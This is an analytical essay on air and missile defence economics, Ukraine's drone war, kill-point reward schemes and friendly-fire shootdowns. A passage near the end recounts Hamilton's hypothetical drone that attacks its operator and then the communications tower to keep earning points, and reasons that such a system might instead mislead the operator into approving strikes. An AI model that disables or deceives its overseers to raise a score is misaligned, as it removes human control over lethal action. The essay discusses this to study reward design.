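McNamara's prediction depends on cost. A rival has little reason to add missiles if the defender can offset each one for less than it costs to build. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, made this a condition for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's research programme on defences against nuclear missiles. Any new defence had to be effective, able to survive an attack, and "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that extending it had to cost less than the extra missiles and countermeasures needed to overcome it. Reagan adopted the survivability and cost conditions that May in a White House directive, *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), which says that a defence meeting the cost condition would create "a powerful incentive not to respond with additional offensive arms".

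In the simplest case, a defence passes when its cost per kill is below the price of the attacking weapon, which means a cost-exchange ratio below one. Only the cost of adding to the defence counts, which includes a new radar needed to stop more missiles but not a radar the defender has already paid for. The price of the attacking weapon is irrelevant to a single shot, but it matters here because it affects what the attacker will build next.

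In *A Curious Criterion*, Costlow (2022) argues against rejecting a missile defence because it fails this test. The test assumes that the rival knows the true costs, wants to defeat the defence, can afford to, and does not already believe he can defeat it. Senior Russians have often said that they can already defeat American defences, and if they believe it, they may see no need to build more. Costlow also objects that nobody judges other weapons this way. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* cost about $13 billion, and a weapon able to sink it surely costs far less. His main objection is that the test ignores what a defence protects. If interceptors stopped ten North Korean warheads headed for American cities, nobody would complain that they had cost more than the missiles.

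The last argument is right about whether a defence is worth having against a fixed number of missiles, but Nitze was asking whether the number would stay fixed. The comparison with a carrier is weaker, because a carrier can do many things besides survive an attack, while a missile defence loses much of its value if the rival can cheaply add enough missiles to overwhelm it.

According to a memorandum that the U.S. Department of State later published, the criteria had also shielded Reagan's programme from the charge of being destabilising, although Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had never been enthusiastic about them. Nitze himself believed that American technology could not yet meet the criteria.

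### Does Golden Dome pass?

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile shield for the whole United States, now called Golden Dome. The Pentagon puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years, and Congress had approved roughly $24 billion by May 2026 (The Fiscal Times' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Could Cost $1.2 Trillion* (2026)). In May the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system with the capabilities Trump's order calls for would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems. The Pentagon has published few details of its design, and the CBO calls its version "one illustrative approach" (PBS's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026)).

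About 60 per cent of the CBO's total is for interceptors in orbit, which would hit intercontinental missiles during the first three to five minutes of flight, while their engines are still burning. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* explains that the interceptors have to orbit low enough to reach a missile in that time. Air resistance at that height limits them to about five years of service, and at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. The CBO therefore estimates that engaging ten missiles launched almost together would take 7,800 satellites and cost about $720 billion over 20 years.

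That comes to 780 satellites and $72 billion per missile. If the cost rises in proportion, an eleventh missile would cost the United States another $72 billion. Even if that missile cost Russia $500 million with its warheads and silo, a deliberately high guess, the ratio would be 144 to 1. If the CBO's estimate were ten times too high, this layer would still fail Nitze's test by a wide margin. The estimate may instead be too low. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, reports an American Physical Society estimate that stopping one modern solid-fuelled missile could take at least 1,600 interceptors.

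Supporters reply that the United States has almost no protection now. Even a moderate-sized attack would overwhelm its 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, which are in Alaska and California, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. Russia and China are also fielding hypersonic missiles and advanced cruise missiles, which the existing system was not designed to stop. Interceptors in orbit would add a chance to destroy a missile before it releases its warheads.

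They also question the action-reaction argument. Trump's order says that the threat has grown over the past 40 years (Hernandez (2026), in *Trump's 'Golden Dome' missile defense system estimated to cost a whopping $1.2T*). The United States had only a limited defence throughout that time, so restraint did not persuade its rivals to stop. Costlow adds that even an imperfect shield can deter an enemy by ruling out a small coercive strike. If the shield could stop 200 missiles, an enemy would have to send more than 200, which would look like the start of an all-out nuclear attack and invite retaliation on that scale.

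General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says that the CBO "is not estimating what I'm building". He has told Congress that the interceptors in orbit will not go into production if they prove unaffordable, and has suggested using interceptors that strike later in a missile's flight (MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*). Golden Dome could therefore be built without the orbital interceptors, the layer that does worst on Nitze's test.

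The supporters' case is strongest for a limited shield against a small arsenal, judged by how much damage it prevents, and much weaker for a shield against Russia or China. The CBO says that even the system it estimates at $1.2 trillion could not fully counter a large attack by either country (Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026)), and both can afford more missiles. If the ratio is anywhere near 144 to 1, North Korea could also add missiles more easily than the United States could add satellites.

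In May 2025 Russia and China issued a joint statement warning that Golden Dome would fuel an arms race, according to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026). They could have issued that warning without planning to build more weapons. Both countries were also modernising their missiles before Trump ordered the project, so it will be hard to tell how much of any later increase is a response to it. Similarly, in 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, though he may have wanted them anyway.

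### From propellers to jets over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced several rounds of action and reaction in four years. Russia began launching Shahed drones in September 2022. They were slow enough for soldiers to shoot down with machine guns, so Ukraine sent out mobile gun teams in pickup trucks. Russia then flew many of them higher, beyond the range of the guns.

Ukraine responded next with interceptor drones. The state opened a competition for designs in April 2024, and within two years interceptors accounted for about 30 per cent of the drones Ukraine destroyed. According to the exiled Russian news site Meduza (2026), radars, cameras and microphones tuned to the Shahed's piston engine find the target, and some interceptors steer themselves in the last stage of flight. Each interceptor costs a few thousand dollars.

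The Russian military received its first jet-powered version, the Geran-3, in early 2025. It was essentially the propeller-driven Geran-2 with a small Chinese jet engine, a shorter range and a smaller warhead. Meduza says that Russia developed it because Ukraine's defences, especially interceptor drones, had become so effective. This explanation fits the mass launches of 2026 better than the original design, because Ukraine's competition was less than a year old when the first jets arrived. Much of the technical detail comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which has an interest in how people see the war, but wreckage and videos support the general picture.

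Reports of the drones' speed differ, partly because they describe different models and different stages of flight.

| Drone | Reported speed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Geran-2, propeller | 150–180 km/h | Meduza |
| Shahed, propeller | Up to 200 km/h | Moskalenko |
| Geran-3, first jet version | 300–350 km/h | Meduza |
| Jet drones in use in September 2026 | 450–500 km/h cruising, up to 650 km/h near the target | Serhiy Rakhmanin, Ukrainian MP |
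| Jet-powered Shahed, model not given | Above 800 km/h | Moskalenko |

Rakhmanin's figures come from The New Voice of Ukraine's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026). The article also reports that President Zelensky said on 26 September that Russia had launched 2,730 jet drones that month and Ukraine had stopped 1,500 of them, or 55 per cent. Two days later he gave the rate as 57 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for all drones in mass attacks. By October the rate for jet drones seems to have risen to about two-thirds.

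Russia gave up part of its price advantage by making its drones faster. Meduza reports estimates that the newest jet models cost several times as much as the old Gerans. At three times the price, a $35,000 drone would cost $105,000, and the cost-exchange ratio for a $4 million Patriot missile would fall from 114:1 to 38:1.

The jets still make sense for Russia if enough of them arrive. When Ukraine stopped 90 per cent of the old drones, each arrival cost Russia $350,000. If Ukraine stops 57 per cent of the jet drones, they are cheaper per arrival as long as each one costs less than about $150,000. If it stops two-thirds, the limit falls to about $117,000. In that case, jets priced at three times the old drones are slightly cheaper per arrival, but jets priced at four times are not. A smaller warhead would make them a worse bargain.

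The price of a suitable interceptor has risen even faster than Russia's costs, so the defence is not cheap. Rakhmanin says cheap versions cost $15,000 to $20,000, but certified systems able to catch such fast drones cost $45,000 to $100,000. That is roughly 20 to 50 times the price of a Sting. If 60 per cent of attempts succeed, each kill costs $75,000 to $167,000, or 0.7 to 1.6 times the price of a $105,000 drone.

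Interceptor drones easily passed Nitze's test against the propeller-driven Shahed, with a ratio of about 0.2. Russia therefore had little reason to respond with more of the same drones, but it could still build a different drone. Nitze's test covers this response because it includes the cost of countermeasures, and Ukraine's defence may no longer pass once that cost is counted.

Ukraine has several faster interceptors but cannot yet build them in quantity. The defence ministry approved a jet-powered model, the Alexa Spatium, on 21 August 2026. On 23 September Zelensky announced successful tests of four new interceptors, though officials said they were not ready for mass production. Engines are the main obstacle. Rakhmanin says Russia has at least two factories making small jet engines and can also buy cheap Chinese ones, while Ukraine makes only small numbers and cannot get the Chinese engines.

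For now, aircraft and conventional air defences account for most interceptions of jet drones. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000*, puts the cost of stopping one at $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the method. Ukraine may soon need to stop more of them. Zelensky says that Russia plans to spend $12 billion next year on jet drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before they strike. If all of that went to jet drones at $105,000 each, it would buy about 9,500 a month, more than three times the number launched in September. However, some of the money would go to loitering munitions, and Ukraine's president is the only source for the plan.

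### Can more investment eventually favour the defence?

If both sides keep spending more, the attacker may gain at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) call this offensive-then-defensive scaling in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They compare it to building a wall along a border. A wall that covers only half the border is almost useless because the attacker can go round it, so doubling its length can make it far more than twice as valuable.

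Their simplest model is about software. A program contains *N* hidden flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, and the attacker can use any flaw that he finds and the defender does not. If each side puts in enough effort to find *e* flaws, the attacker can expect to end up with

*e* × (*N* − *e*) / *N*

usable ones. With ten flaws, an effort of 2 on each side gives the attacker 1.6, an effort of 5 gives 2.5, an effort of 8 gives 1.6 again, and an effort of 10 gives none. The defender has then found everything.

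The same pattern appears in any contest that meets four conditions. First, fully covering a point stops an attack there. Second, the defender can fully cover every point with enough investment. Third, the attacker can find gaps when the defender invests less. Fourth, the attack does real damage if it succeeds at even one point, and fails overall if it is stopped at every point.

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Ten of 100 missiles get through, and 100 get through if both sides fire ten times as many. A solid wall of interceptors would change this, but the interceptors would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might manage it, because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn,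 but they call this "plausible but far from certain".

The fight against the propeller-driven Shaheds partly supports the theory. The number of drones that got past Ukraine's defences fell from 987 in December 2025 to 722 in April 2026, while both sides were sending up more drones. If the scaling for missiles had applied, more drones would have got through as launches and interceptors increased. The evidence is weak because other things besides the number of interceptors changed in those months, and nobody knows whether the two sides' investments grew at the same rate, as the theory assumes.

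The first condition no longer held once the jet drones appeared. Rakhmanin says they are too fast for Ukraine's current interceptor drones to catch, so adding more of those interceptors would do little. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish growth in the number of weapons from technical change that alters what each weapon can achieve. Their prediction concerns growth in numbers, so it does not cover Russia's move to jet drones, which was a technical change.

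Their model also has only one round, in which both sides use everything they have. They suspect that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but say they have not explored this in depth. In Ukraine, the time between rounds matters a great deal. To benefit from scale, Ukraine would have to cover the country against one type of drone before Russia fielded the next in large numbers. In 2026, it had not finished doing so against propeller-driven drones when jet-powered ones arrived in their thousands.

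## What are automated defences rewarded for, and what does that leave out?

The public judges a defence by its interception rate, as in Zoria's headline *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026). A higher rate normally goes with less damage, but it becomes a poor guide to damage once people start working to raise it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when a government uses them for control.

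### A better rate and more damage

Suppose 100 threats arrive. Ninety are minor and would each do 1 unit of damage, while ten are major and would each do 20. A minor threat takes one interceptor to stop, and a major one takes three. A sensible defender stops the major threats first, because each interceptor used on them prevents about 6.7 units of damage instead of 1.

| Priority | Interceptors | Interception rate | Damage |
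|---|---|---|---|
| Major threats first | 60 | 40% | 60 |
| Major threats first | 90 | 70% | 30 |
| Minor threats first | 90 | 90% | 200 |

As long as the defender's priorities stay the same, the interception rate is a good measure. Going from 60 interceptors to 90 raises it from 40 to 70 per cent and halves the damage. But if the ministry starts promoting commanders who reach 90 per cent, a commander with 90 interceptors can get there only by stopping every minor threat and letting every major one through. Each major threat let through frees enough interceptors to stop three minor ones, so the rate rises by 2 percentage points and the damage by 17 units.

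This happens because the major threats are harder to stop. If they also took one interceptor each, the rate would be 90 per cent whichever threats the defender chose, but the damage could range from 10 to 200. Ballistic missiles fit the original example better, since they carry larger warheads than drones and require scarcer interceptors.

On the night of 5 August 2026, Russia attacked Ukraine with 28 missiles and 115 drones. Ukraine's air force reported that it had shot down or suppressed 98 of the drones, or 85 per cent. The other 17 drones and the missiles that got through struck 26 places, and Korabelov.info's *24 ballistic missiles overnight* (2026) attributes the deaths to a shortage of defences against ballistic missiles. Ukraine could have reported stopping 69 per cent of the missiles and drones combined even if it had stopped no missiles.

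As with Israel's missile defence, the rate also depends on what officials count. After an attack by 139 drones in March 2025, Ukraine's air force said that it had shot down 78 and that another 34 had not reached their targets, but it did not account for the other 27 (Malenko's *Ukraine's air force says Russia launched 139 drones, ballistic missile overnight* (2025)). The rate is 56 per cent without the 34 and 81 per cent with them. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have stopped all eight drones in a raid on Moscow in May 2023, but journalists counted up to 25, and three hit apartment blocks (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Восемь из 25 или 32* (2023)). If there were 25 drones and the ministry stopped eight, the rate would be 32 per cent.

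### Why rivalry favours what is easy to count

A crew can log its interceptions, cost per kill and reaction time on the night of an attack. Several other results of the same engagements are much harder to measure:

- **Falling debris.** A drone destroyed over a city still lands on it. Online.ua's *Air defense destroyed Iskander-M and 149 drones during Russian air attack* mentions wreckage falling in several places, but the headline figure is the number destroyed.
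- **Risk to civil aircraft.** A near miss leaves no trace unless somebody records it.
- **Depleted reserves.** Anyone can count the interceptors left, but their shadow price is a guess.
- **Escalation.** This depends on what the enemy's leaders conclude from the engagement, which the defender may never learn.

Competition gives more weight to the results that can be counted. Suppose two companies each offer an anti-aircraft gun, and one gun takes two extra seconds to check whether its target is an airliner. Almost no trial includes an airliner, so the buyer sees that both guns get the same number of kills and that the one with the check is slower.

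The enemy also punishes some mistakes much faster than others. Drones that get past a defence do damage that night, while running out of ammunition matters only when the next wave comes. Debris may fall on people who had no say in buying the system. Rivalry can therefore push defenders to correct a performance measure that leads to lost battles, but it does much less to reduce harm to bystanders.

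### Ukraine's points for kills

Ukraine has gone further than most countries in rewarding military units according to a score. Its Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, began in August 2024. A unit films a strike and uploads the video, analysts in Kyiv check it, and the unit receives points to spend on equipment in an online shop called Brave1 Market. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* reports that units ordered $1 billion of equipment in the shop's first year. Most of the points are for attacks on ground targets, but the scheme also covers air defence.

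Ukraine's government classifies the point values, but officials and commanders have disclosed many of them. The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* reports that officials raised the reward for killing a Russian soldier from 2 points to 6 as Russia came to rely on small groups of infantry. They later raised it to 12. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs Brave1, said Ukrainian drones had been destroying Russian vehicles so quickly that Russia moved them back from the front and sent in infantry (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026)). The drones' success had helped make the old values outdated.

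Reports differ on how many points a tank is worth. In June 2025 Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's drone forces, announced a cut from 40 to 8, according to Digi24's *Ce valorează mai mult pentru un militar ucrainean*. But the Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026), by the US Army lawyer Ronald Alcala, still gives 40. Officials may have reversed the cut, or some reports may have used an old list. UNIAN (2026) reports further values from an interview with a battalion commander.

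| Result | Points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 12 | Lieber Institute |
| Drone operator killed | 25 | Lieber Institute |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 | Lieber Institute |
| Tank destroyed | 40 or 8 | Lieber Institute; Digi24 |
| Helicopter destroyed | 100 | UNIAN |
| Aircraft shot down | 200 | UNIAN |
| Wounded Ukrainian evacuated from the front line | About 120 | UNIAN |

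A basic attack drone costs 1.3 points. Killing a three-person Russian drone crew earns 75 points, enough for 57 new drones.

### Did the points change what units attacked?

The rewards probably did have an effect, although the evidence is mostly testimony. *Points For Kills* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Politico article, reports that kills doubled in a month after an earlier increase in the reward for killing infantry. Some of the rise in kills may have come from better filming or more Russian assaults.

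Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War says soldiers could previously concentrate on the infantry and tanks in front of them. Ukraine's revised points encourage them to go after harder targets, including barracks and trucks more than 100 kilometres away (*Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026)).

Rewarding one target more can also lead units to neglect another. Soon after Brovdi's announcement, a Russian war reporter wrote that Ukrainian pressure on supply lines had eased and that all the effort was now going into hunting drone crews. He was only one observer, but he was warning his own side and had no reason to praise the scheme. Brovdi denied that pilots would ignore valuable targets, saying he knew of none who would let an armoured column pass because there was no bonus for hitting it.

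Soldiers have also described ways of earning points without doing more damage. One told the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits and deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled. Oleksii Arestovych, a former presidential adviser and now a harsh government critic, claims that 20 or 30 drones may fly into one tank, each counting as a separate hit (Strana (2026)). He cites unnamed soldiers, so his figures deserve little weight, but the complaint to the BBC describes a similar problem. If such repeat hits are counted, the roughly 820,000 hits Ukraine recorded on video in 2025 would overstate the number of separate targets.

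A high score doesn't necessarily show skill. An officer in the Khartiia brigade told Radio Svoboda (2025) that the top-ranked units were around Pokrovsk because half of the Russian assaults were there. A skilled unit on a quiet part of the front has fewer targets, so it earns fewer points and less equipment.

Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme and later became defence minister, says it provides reliable data and makes better use of scarce resources. Some front-line soldiers like it because it replaces the drones they lose. The US military lawyers Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski argue in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that the videos create a record that can deter and expose unlawful attacks. They also see a risk that a unit chasing points will strike on incomplete information or withhold footage of a questionable attack. Alcala thinks the scheme is lawful but worries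 that rewards could influence soldiers' judgement in doubtful cases. The scheme partly addresses this concern by awarding ten times as many points for capturing a soldier as for killing one.

### Points for interceptions

Shooting down Shaheds already earned a lot of points in July 2025, according to Yurii Fedorenko, commander of the Achilles drone regiment, who objected to comparing that work with flying drones close to the enemy (Objectiv (2025)). He accepted that interceptions were important, but crews usually make them from a second line, at less risk. About 4 per cent of the hits recorded in 2025, or 32,000, were on attack and reconnaissance drones, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov on results of Drone Army. Bonus* (2026).

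In 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence extended the scheme to mobile gun teams and army helicopters (*Updated e-Points system*). On 4 December it added the jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones as targets. A short-range air-defence unit now earns five times as many points for one of these as for a propeller-driven Shahed. The ministry wants units to adopt fast interceptor drones and automatic gun turrets, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defence Ministry incentivizes troops to destroy Geran drones*. Russia had already launched thousands of jet-powered drones in September, more than two months before the ministry added the reward.

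Five times the points may not cover the extra cost of stopping a jet. Even the cheapest interceptor suitable for jets costs as much as six or seven Stings. If both types of interceptor succeed equally often, a unit seeking the most points for its money would still hunt the older Shaheds. In practice, crews must deal with whatever flies into their area, and the state also supplies interceptors outside the scheme, so the bonus may still encourage crews to try the new weapons.

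The announced bonus depends on the type of drone. Unlike Palmas's simulated reward, it is the same for a jet drone heading for a field as for one heading for a power station. Weighting the points by target would be difficult because nobody can be sure what a destroyed drone would have hit.

### A thought experiment about a drone and its operator

Brovdi trusts his pilots to ignore the points when following them would be absurd, but a machine trained only to maximise a score has no such judgement. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story about this at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In it, a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes refused permission to strike. The drone attacked the operator, whose refusals kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalised that,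 it attacked the communications tower that relayed the operator's orders.

Many news reports presented this as a real simulation. The Air Force denied having run one, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. The story is therefore not evidence that any drone has behaved this way.

Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each of ten sites it strikes, and its operator forbids four of the strikes. The drone earns 60 points if it obeys and 100 if it gets rid of the operator. A penalty of more than 40 points for attacking the operator makes obedience the better choice, but only until the drone finds another way to block the order. Penalising each method separately leaves the incentive to block orders in place. A designer could instead reward only the strikes the operator has approved, but the drone might then gain by misleading the operator into approving them.

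### Selection without a written objective

A score can shape weapons even if nobody programs it into them. Suppose a government buys equal numbers of two types of interceptor drone. One has a heavy warhead and destroys 70 targets per 100 flights; the other has a light warhead and destroys 60. If the government divides each new order in proportion to each type's kills, the heavy type's share grows from 50 to 82 per cent after ten orders. If the heavy warhead also scatters more dangerous debris, this policy unintentionally worsens the debris problem.

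Traits spread in this way when they raise the score or come with something that does. A harmful trait that doesn't affect the score gains no advantage, but nothing removes it either.

Ukraine has parts of such a system. High-scoring units can buy more equipment, and the top two earned 18 per cent of all points in one month, according to Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*. In January 2026 the government honoured the manufacturers whose drones had killed the most Russians (ArmyInform's *Nearly 820,000 Targets Hit and 240,000 Russians Eliminated*, 2026). The defence ministry also uses data from the scheme to set requirements for its central purchases (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*). Some of the selection is deliberate, since Ukraine encourages the use of drones in which AI recommends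 targets and controls the last moments of flight (the Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*).

The United States plans to buy autonomous weapons in a similar way. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems and lead to a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October, reported by MeriTalk, that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut". They also want regional commanders to choose their own mix of systems, which could stop a single score from deciding everything.

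There is a good case for buying on this kind of evidence. Ukraine's ordinary procurement relies on annual plans, and feedback on a weapon's performance almost never reaches its manufacturer, according to CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital*. Companies can also build to satisfy a written specification, which doesn't change when the enemy does. A weapon that works only in demonstrations will soon fail in combat, where the opponent is trying to defeat it.

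But combat tests a weapon only in the conditions that happen to occur. Ukraine's interceptor drones had done well in good weather before the severe winter of 2026. The Kyiv Independent's *Winter has grounded Ukraine's interceptor drones, gutting Kyiv's air defense* reported that they then struggled with cold batteries, snow and low cloud while Russian strikes were leaving millions without power. A cold chamber could have exposed the battery problem earlier and with far less harm.

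Rare faults are even harder to find this way. Suppose an automated gun wrongly fires on a civil aircraft once in every 10,000 engagements, on average. It has a 74 per cent chance of getting through its first 3,000 engagements without doing so, and by then its maker may have won a large order on the strength of that record. Tests designed to provoke the fault could reveal it sooner, but the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, says the Pentagon has sharply cut back its testing of major weapons and its assessment of risks to civilians.

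## When do automated defences fire on the wrong target?

A defence can shoot down an airliner even when all its equipment is working, because it has to decide before anybody can be sure what a track is. The firing threshold again comes from weighing a leaker against a wrongful shot. If *L* is the loss from letting a hostile weapon through and *F* the loss from hitting a friendly or civil aircraft, the defender should fire when the probability *p* that the track is hostile is high enough:

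*p* > *F* / (*L* + *F*).

With *L* = 10 and *F* = 90, the threshold is 0.9. If fear of a leaker leads the crew to raise *L* to 90, the threshold falls to 0.5, and the crew will fire at tracks that are almost as likely to be friendly as hostile. The higher value may be correct if the enemy has begun to use chemical warheads. If the crew is merely more frightened, it will hit more friendly aircraft for no good reason.

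Firing also uses up an interceptor. If each interceptor has a kill probability *k* and a shadow price *c*, the threshold for firing becomes (*F* + *c*/*k*) / (*L* + *F*). With *c*/*k* = 1, the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.91, so a shortage of interceptors makes a defence slightly less likely to fire.

The threshold for firing can be very low when the feared weapon could kill many people. Course slides about the Patriot (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2004) compare possibly thousands of deaths from failing to fire with fewer than ten from shooting down a friendly aircraft. If the figures are 1,000 and ten, firing is expected to kill fewer people than holding fire once the probability that the target is hostile exceeds about 1 per cent. If the aircraft might be an airliner with 290 people on board, the threshold is 22 per cent.

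### How a good classifier can be wrong most of the time

The probability *p* depends on the classifier and on the base rate, the share of tracks that are hostile. Suppose a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time on both hostile and friendly tracks. If half of 10,000 tracks are hostile, it correctly labels 4,750 hostile tracks and mislabels 250 friendly ones as hostile, so a hostile label is right 95 per cent of the time.

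If only 100 of the 10,000 aircraft are hostile, the classifier correctly labels 95 of them as hostile but also mislabels 495 friendly aircraft. A hostile label is then right only 16 per cent of the time, although the classifier has not changed.

| Share of tracks that are hostile | Chance that a hostile label is right | Accuracy needed for a threshold of 0.5 | Accuracy needed for a threshold of 0.9 |
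|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 90% | 98.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 99% | 99.89% |
| About 1 in 4,000 | 0.5% | 99.975% | 99.997% |

A setting that suits a mass attack can therefore be disastrous when most aircraft are friendly. Suppose the defence fires at every track labelled hostile, every shot hits, and *L* and *F* are again 10 and 90. When half the tracks are hostile, the total loss is 25,000, compared with 50,000 if the defence never fires. When one track in a hundred is hostile, the total loss is 44,600, compared with 1,000 if it never fires.

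Electronic identification has the same weakness. Suppose enemy weapons never answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, and 5 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to answer because of faults. If there are 99 friendly aircraft for every enemy weapon, about five of them will be silent, so a silent track has roughly a one-in-six chance of being hostile. If the defender's own equipment fails, every track appears silent and the chance falls to one in a hundred, but a crew that doesn't know about the failure will still treat silence as a warning.

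### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civil and military aircraft. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board (Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*).

The Aegis system on the Vincennes correctly tracked an airliner that was flying slowly and climbing in a civil air corridor, but the crew misread the data and concluded that the plane was descending at the speed of a fighter. The captain, Will Rogers, so ordered two missiles fired, which hit the airliner nine miles away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

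Aegis also made the mistake easier. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the computer first gave the airliner track number 4474, then switched the airliner to a number used by another ship and reassigned 4474 to an American jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, his crew told him it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the jet, but the airliner was climbing at about 360 knots.

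The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had already judged from his own radar that the aircraft was an airliner. He assumed that Aegis gave Rogers a better picture, so he did not pass on his assessment.

The Pentagon's investigation blamed mistakes by a crew under severe stress. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft was not joining the attack. Rogers was therefore looking for proof that the aircraft was harmless, which implies a low firing threshold. A captain who holds fire only when he is 90 per cent sure that a track is harmless will fire when the chance that it is hostile exceeds 10 per cent, so he is treating letting an attacker through as nine times as bad as a mistaken shot. If the ship could at worst have lost its crew of about 400, counting all lives equally would give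 a threshold of at least 42 per cent against an airliner with 290 people on board.

Crowe and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for operators and changes to the Aegis displays, but no disciplinary action (Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*). A memorandum in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) also directed that an administrative censure be withdrawn. The display changes suggest that officials saw a problem with the equipment even though they attributed the shooting to human error.

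### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries were there mainly to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine missiles that threatened defended areas. The batteries fired at all nine and stopped at least eight, and probably the ninth.

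In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board puts the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. The Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to the board, this design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for conditions in Iraq.

Patriot distinguishes missiles from aircraft far more reliably than the classifier in the table, but it had an enormous number of chances to make a mistake. If each of about 60 coalition batteries had seen every flight, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, and two mistaken shootings would be fewer than one in a million. The true number of observations was lower, because no battery could see the whole theatre. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American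 batteries, of which the two friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent. (MANPRINT is an Army programme that fits equipment to the people who use it.)

An RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the programmed criteria were broad enough to fit the jet's descent because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

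The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and sent an IFF challenge, which the Tornado did not answer. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air picture.

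The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks and had engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. The British inquiry found that the crew had followed the self-defence rules, but that its training had not focused on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

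After this shooting, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that targets could be checked before a battery fired. When a false ballistic missile track appeared, probably because of radar interference, the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the officer meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode the order allowed the first available launcher to fire. With no missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18.

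An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. The computer had created the false track and then carried out an attack the officer did not intend to order. In the Tornado case, by contrast, the computer mislabelled the aircraft and the crew chose to fire.

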